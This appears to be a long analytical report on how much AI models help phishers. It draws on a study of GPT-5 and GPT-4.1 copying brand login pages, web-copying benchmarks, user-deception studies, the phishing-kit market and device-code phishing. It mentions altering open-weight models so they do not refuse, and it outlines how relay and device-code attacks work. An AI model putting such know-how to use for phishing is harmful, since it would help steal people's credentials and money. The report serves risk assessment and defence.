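GPT-5 refused 18.8% of the 2,072 requests to copy a famous company's login page, but most of the pages it did produce were generic login forms. Only 161 of its 1,682 pages (9.6%) contained the brand's name, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. Fewer than 8% of all requests to GPT-5 therefore led to a page with the company's name on it, although the refusal rate alone would suggest that it complied with about four in five.

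It is unclear whether OpenAI intended this. The model may have left brands out because OpenAI trained it to, or because it was bad at the task. The general web design tests described below make the second explanation unlikely.

### What the tests leave out

The biggest gap is the choice of brands. All four are famous, and phishers can already buy kits for them, so the researchers tested the models where they add least. The researchers deliberately left out regional brands because a poor copy might only show that the training data contained little about the brand. That is reasonable for comparing models, but someone assessing the risk to a credit union in Ohio would want to know how well models copy brands that are rare in their training data.

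The models were also old by late 2026. "GPT-5" was GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and "Gemini" was a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light and cheap model. GPT-4.1, the strongest performer, came out in April 2025, about a year and a half before the study appeared. The models couldn't look at their own pages and correct them, as the strongest recent screenshot-to-code systems do. Both points suggest that the results understate what is possible now.

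Nearly a third of the pages were faulty, and the models redid these after two of the researchers adjusted the requests. A beginner might be less patient or less skilled at this. But someone who knew a little HTML would also edit the code by hand, which the researchers never did. The study describes an unusually diligent user who cannot program, and there may not be many such people.

The ratings measure how closely a copy resembles the real page, not how well it deceives people. Participants had the real page next to the copy and unlimited time, while a victim has only the fake page and a reason to hurry. A page rated 2 might still catch the many people who don't remember exactly what the real one looks like. Only 34 of the 61 raters in the study had heard of Wells Fargo. It is just as possible that a page rated 4 would do no better than one rated 2, if most victims don't look closely at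 either.

None of the pages went online, so a high functional rate in the laboratory is not evidence of how long a page would last on a real server before someone reported it.

### General tests of copying web pages

Studies of phishing pages are few and slow to appear. General screenshot-to-code tests are much more frequent and cover newer models. The standard test, Design2Code, uses 484 real web pages. A model receives a screenshot of a page and writes code to reproduce it. A program scores the result on how many of the original's blocks reappear, how well their text, position and colour match, and how similar the whole image is. ScreenBench, a later and harder set, comes from the ScreenCoder project of Jiang and colleagues.

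Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorkspace*, ran both tests on a range of models. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Model | Design2Code | ScreenBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 89.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 80.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.2 | 83.4 |

Design2Code has little room left to measure improvement. GPT-4V, from 2023, is only four points behind Opus 4.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below GPT-4V despite being a much stronger model in general. ScreenBench separates the generations better, with a gain of ten points over the same period. Models now copy nearly all the words on a page but still put some of them in the wrong place, and Opus 4.8 scores 93.7 for text on ScreenBench but 73.9 for position.

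Letting a model check its work improves its score slightly. GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 on Design2Code in a single attempt and 91.8 when it could compare screenshots and revise. It reached 93.6 with a system that Xiao and colleagues built to keep a structured record of the differences.

Automatic scores can mislead, so ratings by people are more useful here. In *FullFront*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people rate pages that models made from screenshots on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 received 8.9, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each received 8.5, and the best open-source model they tried, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received 5.7. Participants in PhishGen gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 much lower ratings for login pages.

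The gap exists partly because every request in this part of FullFront came with a screenshot, while many in PhishGen had only words. The FullFront pages were also easier to match because other models had written them. GPT-4o rebuilt each real page from a screenshot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made it more elaborate. Models are likely to be good at reproducing pages in the style that models write, whereas real login pages use companies' own fonts and design rules.

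Even so, GPT-5's rating of 8.5 suggests that it could copy a login form. It seems more likely that it produced generic pages in the phishing tests because it was asked for a particular company's login page. This is an inference, since the two studies used slightly different versions of the model.

Sun and colleagues also found that models often copy a page correctly but answer questions about it wrongly. GPT-5 got fewer than 60% of multiple-choice questions about size, spacing and alignment right, while human experts scored about 95% on a smaller set of such questions. In 31 of 100 sampled questions, GPT-5 gave the wrong answer but wrote the page's code correctly. The model may be relying on its knowledge of how such pages usually look, although the researchers say their results don't rule out memorisation. If it does rely on such knowledge, it should copy a conventional login page more accurately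 than an unusual one.

### Looks, behaviour and login forms

In a survey, Zhang and colleagues found that visual fidelity and correct function often diverge. The clearest recent example is *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models by giving them sets of screenshots from 95 web applications and asking for working versions, with no description of what the buttons should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest for visual fidelity, at 73.2 out of 100, but only 8.1 for behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest behaviour score, at 36.8. All of Sonnet's applications ran, 96% of them at the first attempt, so its low behaviour score reflects what the applications did once they were running.

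These numbers are not reassuring, because a fake login page has to do very little compared with what the behaviour score measures. That score gives features that carry information from one page to another, such as a shopping cart, up to three times as much weight as simple ones, such as a menu that opens. GPT-4.1, which is older than all six models in UI2App, produced a fake login page nearly nine times out of ten.

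Scores for behaviour also vary widely between tests. In *WebViSE* (2026), models built websites from written descriptions. Claude Opus 5 had a pass rate of 56.8% on one benchmark, WebGen-Bench, and scored 97.8 out of 100 for functionality on another, Cookie-Bench. On WebGen-Bench, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3%. These scores don't measure how often login forms would work.

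The newer tests do undermine the assumption that open models are too weak to be a concern. Chen and colleagues included two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which scored higher for behaviour than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on both content sites and shops. PhishGen's open models were small and performed much worse than the commercial ones. Someone with enough computing power could now run a far better open-weight model than those, and could have it altered so that it doesn't refuse. The finding that the willing models were not the competent ones may hold only for the models available in 2025.

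*LongWebBench* (2026) reports that Design2Code and similar tests consist mostly of short, single-screen or static pages. This limits what they show about web development as a whole, but login pages fit that description fairly well, so the general scores should carry over to them reasonably well. Design2Code also isn't confined to famous brands, so the high scores suggest that a model given a screenshot doesn't need to know the company already. This is the best available evidence on little-known brands, and it suggests that their login pages are easy to copy.

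This evidence is still indirect. Chen and colleagues excluded applications that require a login, and Sun and colleagues say that FullFront doesn't test authentication or data storage. Forms were also among the weaker parts of FullFront. No model scored above 0.65 for matching the original's form code, though that score penalises code that works equally well but is written differently. Sun and colleagues also note that earlier datasets often replaced a page's images with generic placeholders or random pictures. A model can therefore do very well on such tests without drawing a company's logo, the part of a login page that most models in PhishGen got wrong.

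## Whether a closer copy deceives more people

In the profit formula, *q* is the share of people who receive a lure and submit their details. It equals *r* × *g*, where *r* is the share of recipients who follow the link and *g* is the share of those visitors who fill in the form. Nobody sees the fake page before clicking, so a closer copy can raise *g* but not *r*. How much it raises *g* depends on what visitors notice.

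### Telling real pages from fake ones

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 20 websites to 22 university students and staff. The researchers scored the answers for 19 of these sites: seven real ones, nine phishing sites captured from the web and three phishing sites they built. Participants knew that some sites were fake and could click around freely, but they were still wrong about 40% of the time. The most successful fake, an exact replica of the Bank of the West homepage at a lookalike address, fooled 20 of the 22, including a security expert who was a customer of the bank.

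Nine years later, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson ran a similar test in Canada with 21 people, 24 sites and an eye tracker (*Why phishing still works*, 2015). In the largest of these studies, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 470 Americans each judged 15 screenshots. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with real ones.

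| Study | People | Fake pages caught | Real pages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamija and colleagues, 2006 | 22 | 53% | 75% |
| Alsharnouby and colleagues, 2015 | 21 | 53% | 79% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 (ordinary phishing pages) | 235 | 51% | 86% |

The 2006 percentages are averages of the per-site results. The share of fakes caught barely changed in 18 years, though this may be partly luck because each study used different sites. People weren't simply guessing, since guessers would call real and fake pages fake equally often, and the 2024 participants called 51% of the fakes and 14% of the real pages fake. All three teams told people to look out for fakes, so ordinary victims probably catch fewer.

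### What people look at

People judging whether a website is genuine look mostly at the page itself. In a 2006 study, five of the 22 participants ignored the browser's address bar and judged only the page's content, and they got the five lowest scores. In an eye-tracking study, people spent 85% of their time looking at the page's content and 6% looking at the address and security indicators. Those who spent more time on the browser's own parts of the screen scored better.

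Several people took visible effort as proof that a site was genuine. Two of those fooled by the Bank of the West replica mentioned its animated bear, one "because that would take a lot of effort to copy", although copying it took the phisher hardly any effort even then.

Some real pages look suspicious, so an accurate copy isn't always convincing. In a 2006 study, 77% of participants called a real E*Trade site for mobile users fake. The site had no graphics, but it was also hosted at another company's web address, so its plain design may not fully explain the distrust. Several participants also distrusted banks' dedicated login pages because the pages lacked images and links.

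Some people will also suspect a perfect copy for no good reason. Alsharnouby and colleagues made exact replicas of two of their university's pages and put them at a misspelt address. Only three of the 21 participants noticed the misspelling, yet eight called one page fake and ten called the other fake. Some complained of outdated content, though it was identical to the content of the real pages. A better copy can't deceive people like these, and their correct answers make the group look more skilled than it was.

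Checking the address bar helped less than security advice suggests. In a 2015 study, 14 participants said they had checked the address at least once, but many misread it. Only 38% of all participants caught a fake PayPal page whose address was a string of numbers. *Deceit and Deception*, a large early user study, found that people can still rate an odd address as highly authentic if it fits the content of the page.

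The information a page requests seems to matter more than how closely it copies the original. In the 2015 study, all but one participant rejected a site that asked for credit card details and offered to check whether the card had been stolen. In the 2006 study, one fake Bank of the West page fooled 91% of participants, while a second fooled 32%. The second page carried urgent warnings and asked for a lot of personal data, though its address was also a string of numbers, which some people noticed.

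### Which flaws give a page away

The other half of the participants in 2024 saw phishing pages that Yuan and colleagues had altered to get past an automatic detector. Some pages had typos. Others had a new background image, extra pictures at the bottom or a password box that showed the password as the user typed it. Typos raised the share of judgements in which people caught the phishing page from 51% to 85%. With the other changes, the share was 50% to 56%, about the same as for unaltered pages.

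The size of a visual change did not reliably predict whether people noticed it. Of 89 comments about pages with a new background, three mentioned the background. When people called a page fake and gave a reason, 38% cited the text, 23% the layout, 23% what the page did or asked for, and 9% the images.

The three visual changes may still have some effect. The estimate for the visible password is consistent with a detection rate of roughly 48% to 62%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The pages also came from a 2018 collection, and people viewed screenshots they couldn't click on.

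If the pattern holds, it favours AI-made pages, whose mistakes are now mostly in positioning rather than wording. The missing logos in PhishGen's pages, which must have lowered their similarity ratings, might also lose a phisher fewer victims than those ratings suggest, though leaving out a logo is a bigger fault than any that Yuan and colleagues tested. Phishers who write their own pages in a language they don't know well would gain most, because a kit cloned from the real site already has the company's own text.

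Knowing the real page offers little protection. In the 2024 study, people who regularly visited a brand's site were slightly more likely to misjudge its pages, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to overconfidence. In the 2015 study, half of the participants failed to spot a fake of their own bank's site. So a mediocre copy of a small credit union's page may still fool many of its regular customers.

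### Experiments with AI-made material

Most recent experiments of this kind test emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular individuals as less suspicious than real phishing emails of the same type and, on average, less suspicious than harmless emails. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each judged 146 emails and mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails, which were synthetic, for legitimate ones. Both results are about *r*, the step before anyone reaches a page.

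The main evidence from people about AI-made pages is still the ratings that Ji and colleagues collected, which measure the pages' likeness to the originals. Researchers could settle whether a closer copy deceives more people by sending everyone the same message, varying only how closely the page resembles the original, and counting how many people fill in the form. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

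### What happened to real victims

Oest and colleagues observed real phishing attacks through the logs of the company being impersonated. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the company's servers or send victims to its real site afterwards, and both leave a record in those logs. If the visitor's browser also carries an identifier from an earlier visit to the real site, the company can tell which customer it was.

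Working with a large financial company, the researchers collected a year of these records, up to September 2019. The records covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company and included 4.8 million visits that the company could trace to a customer. The researchers did not see what visitors typed, so the study's closest measure of a submission rate is the 7.42% fraud rate among traceable customers. The true submission rate was probably higher, because some people must have submitted passwords that no thief used.

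The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security companies detected it about nine hours in, and 37.73% of the visits came after that. Browser warnings then took effect quickly, and within two hours attacks were less than half as effective as before. Campaigns, meaning groups of attacks that shared a domain, lasted 13.55 days on average, and the largest ran for 259 days.

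The top 10% of attacks drew 89.13% of the traceable visits. The researchers inspected some of the most successful sites and found full sets of pages rather than a single login form, as well as methods of hiding from security companies. Five of the 20 largest campaigns translated their pages based on the visitor's location. Two large attacks relayed the real site, so their pages looked identical to it without any copying.

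This is not evidence that better-looking pages steal more, because Oest and colleagues did not measure the pages' appearance, and sites that stay online longer will draw more victims whatever they look like. Of the traceable visits, 62.73% came from mobile devices, whose small screens show less of the address. The laboratory participants saw pages made for laptops and desktops, so their habits may not reflect what people do on phones.

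Google measured submissions more directly in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014), a study of how criminals take over accounts by hand. According to the technology site Techlicious, the study found that 14% of visitors to a phishing page submitted their details on average, with 45% doing so on the most effective pages and 3% on the least. So *g* can vary fifteenfold. Page quality must account for some of that range, but the pages presumably differed in their lures and targets too, so the range is the most that page quality could explain.

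### Simulated attacks at work

Employers who send fake phishing emails to their own staff can observe both *r* and *g*. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a large company that sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password or enabling the hidden commands in an attached file, in 4.14%. Three of the eight emails had attachments, so the 4.14% covers more than passwords.

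The employees took a dangerous action after 73% of their clicks. A perfect page that persuaded everyone who clicked would have raised the number of dangerous actions by 37%. That increase would be valuable to a phisher, but it is the maximum, and a page that was only somewhat better would achieve less.

Changes to what people saw before the page made a bigger difference. The company added a warning to the emails of two-thirds of the employees. Those who saw a short warning took a third as many dangerous actions as those who saw none, and a longer warning did about as well. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on ten simulated campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a health-care organisation. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8%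 clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy, so the choice of story changed *r* by a factor of 17.

The 73% may not hold elsewhere. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The click rate was 12.47%, and the submission rate was 2.99% in the campaigns that asked for credentials. These rates suggest that only about a quarter of those who clicked went on to submit, but this is a rough guess because they come from different sets of campaigns. If so many clickers do give up at the page, a better copy could raise submissions more.

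### Why the measures disagree

Similarity ratings, laboratory judgements and submissions measure different things. Raters judge how alike two pages are with both in front of them, while a victim normally sees only the copy.

Laboratory participants are asked to decide whether a page is fake, a question most victims never consider. About half the pages in these studies were fake, and participants in the 2015 test spent an average of 87 seconds on each site. They also had no pressing reason to log in, such as a parcel to collect or a payroll problem to fix. These conditions make people more suspicious, so the studies probably overstate how many victims a flaw in the page would put off, and may also overstate what a phisher gains by fixing it.

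People who submit their credentials have already believed a message. Dhamija and colleagues cite an experiment in which 72% of students responded to a phishing email that appeared to be from a friend, compared with 16% when the sender was a stranger. Someone who trusts the sender expects a login page, so a passable copy may be enough. A visitor who clicked out of curiosity is still undecided, and the look of the page could affect whether they log in.

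A closer copy probably steals more credentials, up to a point. The gain is largest when the copy replaces a page with obvious errors, and it shrinks rapidly after that. Making a recognisable page near-perfect is unlikely to matter as much as the choice of lure or how long the page stays online.

### When software checks the address

The argument about appearance applies only when a person decides where to enter the password. A password manager stores each password with its site's address and doesn't check how the page looks, so a perfect copy at the wrong address does no better than a crude one. Alsharnouby and colleagues note that at a phishing site a password manager will either warn the user or supply the wrong credentials. Ho and colleagues recommended password managers that work only on the correct domain, after finding that training employees did little good.

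If a password manager doesn't fill in the password on a fake page, the user can usually look it up and type it in. A convincing page could make this more likely, because the user may take the empty box for a glitch. Passkeys make this mistake much less likely because they give the user nothing to type. If the account has no fallback to a password, a closer copy doesn't help an attacker steal the login. It could still help them get card details or an identity document, which a passkey doesn't protect.

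A better copy is worth less to a phisher seeking logins as more accounts open only with a passkey. In the earlier example, a page that fooled 10% more people was worth an extra $100. If half of the people it fooled could log in only with a passkey, the same improvement would add $50.

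## Phishing kits and the market that sells them

How much a model adds to phishing depends on the quality and price of the ready-made pages already available. Researchers study these pages by downloading kits that phishers leave on servers and by reading what buyers and sellers post. The downloaded kits are solid evidence about a rather old and simple kind of phishing. The posts are newer but much less reliable, and most of the people who count them work for companies that sell protection against phishing.

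### How researchers get hold of kits

Some phishers unpack a kit on a web server and leave the archive behind, where anyone can download it. The security company Duo Labs collected more than 3,200 kits this way in a month for *Phish in a Barrel*.

*What's in Phishers* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two and a half years. The researchers' software visited 16.7 million addresses that APWG members had reported between July 2021 and January 2024, and only 46.6% of them responded. Removing error pages left 906,731 distinct phishing sites. The researchers also searched about 1.2 million sites and found 18,865 archives, so fewer than 2% of the sites yielded a kit. Removing duplicates left 13,344 kits.

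Ousat and colleagues drew their 1,300 kits from two sources. A security company's daily feed supplied 732 between December 2022 and March 2023, and a public collection supplied 589. Only 21 kits were in both, so neither source can have come close to including every kit. If both had drawn at random from one fixed pool, this overlap would imply a pool of about 20,000 kits, but that assumption fails because the sources cover different periods.

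The choice of source also changes the results. Ousat and colleagues found that 42.9% of the kits from the feed sent stolen details through the messaging service Telegram, compared with 10% of those from the public collection. Phishers may have moved to Telegram over time, or the two sources may have collected kits from different people. Since more than half of the kits came from a single winter, the study describes early 2023 better than the whole period from 2020.

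### How alike the kits are

*Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution* compares 20,871 kits that forensic teams recovered from attacks and reports that 90% of them share at least 90% of their code with another kit. The kits contain over 182 million lines of code, an average of nearly 9,000 each. In 40% of cases, the kits differed by fewer than about 1,000 words of code.

The researchers also linked each kit to the ones most similar to it to reconstruct a family tree. They tested the method on 235 versions of WordPress, a website program with a public release history, and 73% of the links were correct. The kits' tree looked very different from WordPress's. The researchers think kits often spread as identical or nearly identical copies, with low-effort changes made along the way.

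Ousat and colleagues report a much lower figure, with 276 kits (21%) structurally identical to others. The two results are compatible because Ousat and colleagues counted only exact matches in the structure of the server scripts, while the 90% figure covers near matches in all the code. A kit is also more likely to have a match among 20,871 others than among 1,300.

The largest family that Ousat and colleagues found had 17 kits, which imitated banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. All 17 used the same code to send out the stolen details, but they differed in the messages victims saw, in some intermediate pages and in where the details went.

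Sellers cannot easily charge much for a kit that is copied so widely. Anyone who buys one can resell it or give it away, and the next person only has to change where the stolen logins are sent. A subscription avoids the problem because the operator can keep the important code on its own servers. This may be one reason sellers moved to subscriptions, along with the steady income.

The number of sites a kit serves affects the cost of each fake page. Lim and colleagues removed 5,521 duplicates, an average of 4.4 per kit. That average can only refer to kits that turned up more than once, perhaps 1,300 of them, so about nine in ten kits turned up only once. These single sightings are weak evidence that phishers use a kit only once. Lee and colleagues matched kits to live pages and found an average of about 47 domains per kit. If fewer than 2% of sites expose their files, a kit running on 47 sites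 would turn up less than once on average, so the two findings can both be true.

### What the kits imitate and collect

Banks were the most common specific target in Ousat and colleagues' collection, with 186 kits, followed by cloud services with 151 and credit unions with 112, or almost 9% of all the kits. The credit union figure casts some doubt on the idea that models help most with small institutions that no kit covers. The researchers don't name the credit unions, and a few large ones could account for most of the total, but the assumption that small lenders' pages are missing from the market still needs checking.

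With approval from their university's ethics board, Ousat and colleagues also monitored 292 of the Telegram accounts that the kits used to deliver stolen details. In 101 days they received 8,635 messages, containing 370 payment cards, 425 login codes sent by text message and 509 pairs of usernames and passwords for financial institutions and large companies. They reported the cards to a major issuer, which confirmed it had cancelled all those still active.

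All 370 cards came from 33 kits. The average account received about 30 messages over the whole period, so most copies of a kit probably earn little.

Lee and colleagues sorted their kits by how victims interact with them. Some kits collect everything in a single stage, others take the victim through several stages, and the most demanding type does so in real time. A copy made from one screenshot can replace only a single-stage kit. For the other types, the seller also has to supply the later pages and, for real-time kits, a way to respond to the victim during the visit.

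Buyers also risk getting an insecure kit. Lim and colleagues found at least one potential security flaw in 88.8% of the kits they studied, and 12.5% had backdoors, meaning flaws that someone else could readily use to get in. They suggest that defenders use these flaws to shut phishing sites down early. This would save time, but many kits are hosted on servers that criminals have broken into, so defenders could be interfering with an innocent owner's computer.

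### What captured kits miss

Researchers capture the kits that careless phishers leave behind. Phishers who clean up after themselves probably also have better kits, and Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. They found that 21.8% of kits made no attempt to hide from security companies, but that figure is likely too high for phishing as a whole.

Phishing services are even harder to capture, because the operator runs the important parts and a subscriber's server may hold little of value. A collection of captured kits therefore undercounts relay phishing, even if its collectors find every phisher.

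Pages on website builders leave no kit either. Lim and colleagues found that 38.4% of the phishing sites in their data were on web publishing services such as Wix, which they treat as an alternative to running a server with a kit. Their data come from before AI site builders became common. If more phishers now use them, researchers will learn less and less from captured kits about where fake pages come from.

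*Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* gets around these gaps by studying live pages instead of kit files, so it can include pages whose kits nobody found. But researchers can't see from live pages what happens on the server, where relaying and delivery of the stolen details take place.

The simplest limitation of these studies is their age. Lim and colleagues stopped collecting data in January 2024, and Ousat and colleagues stopped in March 2023. Neither study covers device-code phishing, which is now a large part of the trade.

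### Posts, adverts and prices

The main sources for anything more recent are security companies that monitor criminal forums and chats. Morag's *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets*, from Flare, which sells such monitoring, covers 8,627 posts made over about a year. He found them by searching for terms such as "phishing kits" and "real-time phishing".

Much of that material is not criminal trade. Morag was highly confident that 36.3% of the posts were real threats and judged another 20.5% to be probably real. He classed 22% as scams or fakes, and 21.2% as news, noise or irrelevant. Only 33 posts were clearly sellers' listings, and 101 came from people looking to buy. Most deals happen in private, so the number of posts is a better measure of talk about kits than of sales.

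Morag concludes that relay services such as EvilProxy and Tycoon 2FA now dominate the market, and writes that most of the collected posts mention one or the other. But he counted 334 posts that mention EvilProxy and 240 that mention Tycoon 2FA, with 32 mentioning both, so only 542 posts, or about 6%, mention either. Searching for "real-time phishing" would also bring up more discussion of relays than of plain pages. Relay services may well dominate, but the volume of attacks is better evidence for it.

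More usefully, he finds that 44% of posts mention several kinds of target, usually banks, shops and PayPal together, which he takes as a sign of kits that imitate many brands at once. Some of these posts could be news articles or boastful lists, but the pattern matches what other researchers describe.

The scams may help explain the low prices, since wary buyers pay little, as Florêncio and Herley argued about stolen logins. Subscribers can stop paying if the service is bad, which gives the operator some reason to deliver, but someone who pays once for a file has no such leverage over the seller.

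| Date | What is on offer | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ready-made pages | $10 to more than $800, once | Guardio, which sells protection for web users |
| About 2025 | Basic kits | Free, or from about $20 | Morag, whose employer sells monitoring |
| About 2025 | A high-end kit that one forum user wanted to buy | $2,000 | Morag |
| 2023 to 2026 | Tycoon 2FA subscription | A few hundred dollars a month | Okta, which sells login systems |

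These are asking prices, except for the $2,000, which comes from one person's request. Nobody has published prices for a single product over time, so the table can't show whether static pages have become cheaper since models learned to copy them.

At $300 a month, a Tycoon 2FA subscriber paid $10 a day, the same as the outright price of the cheapest ready-made page. Static pages are cheap because copies are plentiful, not because phishers have no use for them. Once a phisher has subscribed, another page from the service's collection costs nothing extra, so a model that makes pages for less than a cent saves that phisher no money.

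### What buyers pay for

According to the email security company Barracuda, the number of known phishing services doubled during 2025, and 90% of high-volume campaigns used one (ITPro, *Phishing kits soared in popularity last year*). The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting number. It also counts only services that someone had noticed and named, and a rebranded service could count twice.

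Techniques for bypassing multi-factor authentication appeared in 48% of the attacks. The rest did not use them, so phishing pages that collect only a password and perhaps a card number still have buyers.

SecurityWeek reports that a single service, Tycoon 2FA, was responsible for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked in 2025, and that its customers sent more than 30 million emails a month. Microsoft and its partners linked it to about 96,000 victims. Even one year at that rate would mean 360 million emails, or 3,750 for each known victim. The true number of victims is surely higher, but the ratio helps explain why customers would pay for email delivery.

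Taisiia G. (2026), in *Illicit Enterprise*, found the same priority in job adverts. She is an analyst at Intel 471, which sells information about criminal groups. The company examined 197 phishing-related offers from 170 accounts, and recruitment was the largest category, at 31%. Of the recruitment adverts, 57.4% (about 35) sought people who could bring visitors to phishing pages, 11.5% (about seven) sought developers and 9.8% (about six) sought callers to persuade victims by phone.

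The sample is small, but finding visitors seems to be harder than finding pages. People advertise for what they can't easily get, and a criminal who can buy a page for $10 doesn't need to advertise for someone to make one. Most accounts posted only one or two offers, so the market looks like many small suppliers around a few large services. Recruits earn a share of the profits, a monthly fee or a fixed sum per task.

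Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) describes Chinese-language services that sell nearly everything a phishing campaign needs. Google, which also sells security services, looked at a dozen of them in May 2026. Besides phishing pages, operators typically offer personal data, domain names, servers, bulk messaging and money laundering. They target the general public outside China, mostly to steal payment card details, and send many of their lures through encrypted messaging, which phone networks can't filter.

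In these attacks, what the victim types into the fake page appears immediately on the phisher's screen, so the phisher can ask for the bank's one-time code while it is still valid. The phisher then adds the victim's card to a digital wallet on another phone and uses it in shops or at cash machines.

Thieves can spend from a digital wallet without a bank transfer, which weakens Florêncio and Herley's argument that a shortage of money mules is the limit on theft. Some of the problem remains, since the services still sell money laundering. But a thief who can use more of the stolen cards gains more from each extra victim, so has more reason to want convincing pages.

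Copied pages matter in this part of the market. One service, YY Lai Yu, has offered more than 400 templates since November 2025. It covers 119 countries but concentrates on Japan, with pages for banks, brokers, a parcel company, the railways and Nintendo. Customers also get a story to go with the page, such as loyalty points about to expire or a winter subsidy for electricity bills. Google regards this local knowledge, which a foreigner could not easily get from a screenshot, as one of the main things the operators sell.

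Group-IB, another security company, found more than 267 templates in a kit called Outsider, which also lets its operator send a victim back to the payment page to ask for a second card. With collections of this size, sellers would benefit most from automatic copying because they have to keep hundreds of pages up to date. Some already sell AI page generators. Their customers would benefit less, since the page has been a minor part of their work for some time.

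### Signing in on the real page

Device-code phishing needs no fake login page because it abuses a sign-in method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The device displays a short code, and its owner gives it access by entering the code on a phone or computer and logging in there.

In the phishing version, the device belongs to the criminal. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes how victims get a message that seems to come from a document-sharing service, with a code to enter on Microsoft's verification page. The page and the login are genuine, but the victim has unknowingly approved the criminal's device, which receives tokens that open the victim's email and files without a password or any further check.

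According to Security Point Break's *Phishing kits abuse Microsoft login codes to steal cloud access* (2026), Microsoft and the security company Volexity documented the method in February 2025 and attributed early campaigns to a group aligned with Russia. In 2026 it became a subscription product. The FBI, which first saw Kali365 in April, says the service has message templates, a screen for tracking targets and a tool for capturing tokens, all for people with little technical skill.

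Several counts show rapid growth, though none is precise:

- ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) put the rise at 37-fold by early April and counted at least 11 toolkits. ThaiCERT, a Thai computer-emergency team, was passing on a news report, and a multiple that large usually means a very low starting point.
- Mimecast, which sells email security, has seen more than 50,000 campaigns since March 2026.
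- ANY.RUN's *Phishing kit* ranks kit families by the samples that users of its analysis service have examined. EvilTokens, a device-code service, is second with 13,057 and Kali365 third with 9,667. Tycoon 2FA is fourth with 6,724, although it is years older than Kali365. Users submit whatever they find suspicious, so new kits may be overrepresented.

Established phishing services have also added device code phishing. KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, lists Tycoon 2FA among them in *Device Code Phishing is Surging*.

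Buyers also get tools for making money from a stolen login. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* describes a control panel closely related to EvilTokens, with functions for keeping access to an account, reading its email, running payment fraud from it and copying company files. Cisco sells security products too, but its researchers based the description on code that the panel sent out, which is better evidence than an advert.

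This is the clearest case of a growing kind of phishing in which a better copy of the login page, such as one made by a screenshot-to-code model, doesn't help the attacker. The victim signs in at the real address, so inspecting the page or checking the address reveals nothing wrong, and password managers and passkeys work as usual without stopping the attack. The FBI's main advice is for organisations to block this type of sign-in, except in the few cases where their own work depends on it.

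Some attacks still use fake pages. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) shows one with a fake voicemail notice that leads the victim to the code, and Mimecast has seen others that imitate the document-signing company DocuSign. But these notices only have to look plausible, since few people know what the real ones look like. A model can write one from a one-sentence description, and a person can make one from a template.

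The method works only where a service allows sign-in by code, and the 2026 reports are overwhelmingly about Microsoft 365. A criminal who wants a card number or a small bank login still needs a page to collect it. Cheap page copying could therefore matter a good deal for theft from consumers but hardly at all for break-ins to company accounts.

### Lawsuits and takedowns

Companies have used civil courts to take action against the services. Microsoft acted against a subscription service called RaccoonO365 in September 2025, RedVDS in January 2026 and Tycoon 2FA in March. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google took legal action against one provider in late 2025, but gives no figures for that provider's activity before or after the action. The dozen services it described in May 2026 were all mature and still on sale.

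The action against Tycoon 2FA is the best documented. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) reports that a New York court order allowed the company to seize 330 active domains, in coordination with Europol. Cloudflare removed the parts of the service that ran on its own platform. About a dozen companies and police in six countries took part.

CrowdStrike, a security company that handles break-ins for its clients, saw an immediate effect that didn't last. In *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, it reports that activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then recovered. Okta's counts cover a different group, organisations that use Okta to log in to Microsoft's services:

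| Period | Tycoon 2FA phishing attempts that Okta detected |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11,199 |
| August 2025 | 5,982 |
| Month before the takedown of 4 March 2026 | 885 |
| Rest of March 2026 | 1,470 |
| April 2026 | 631 |

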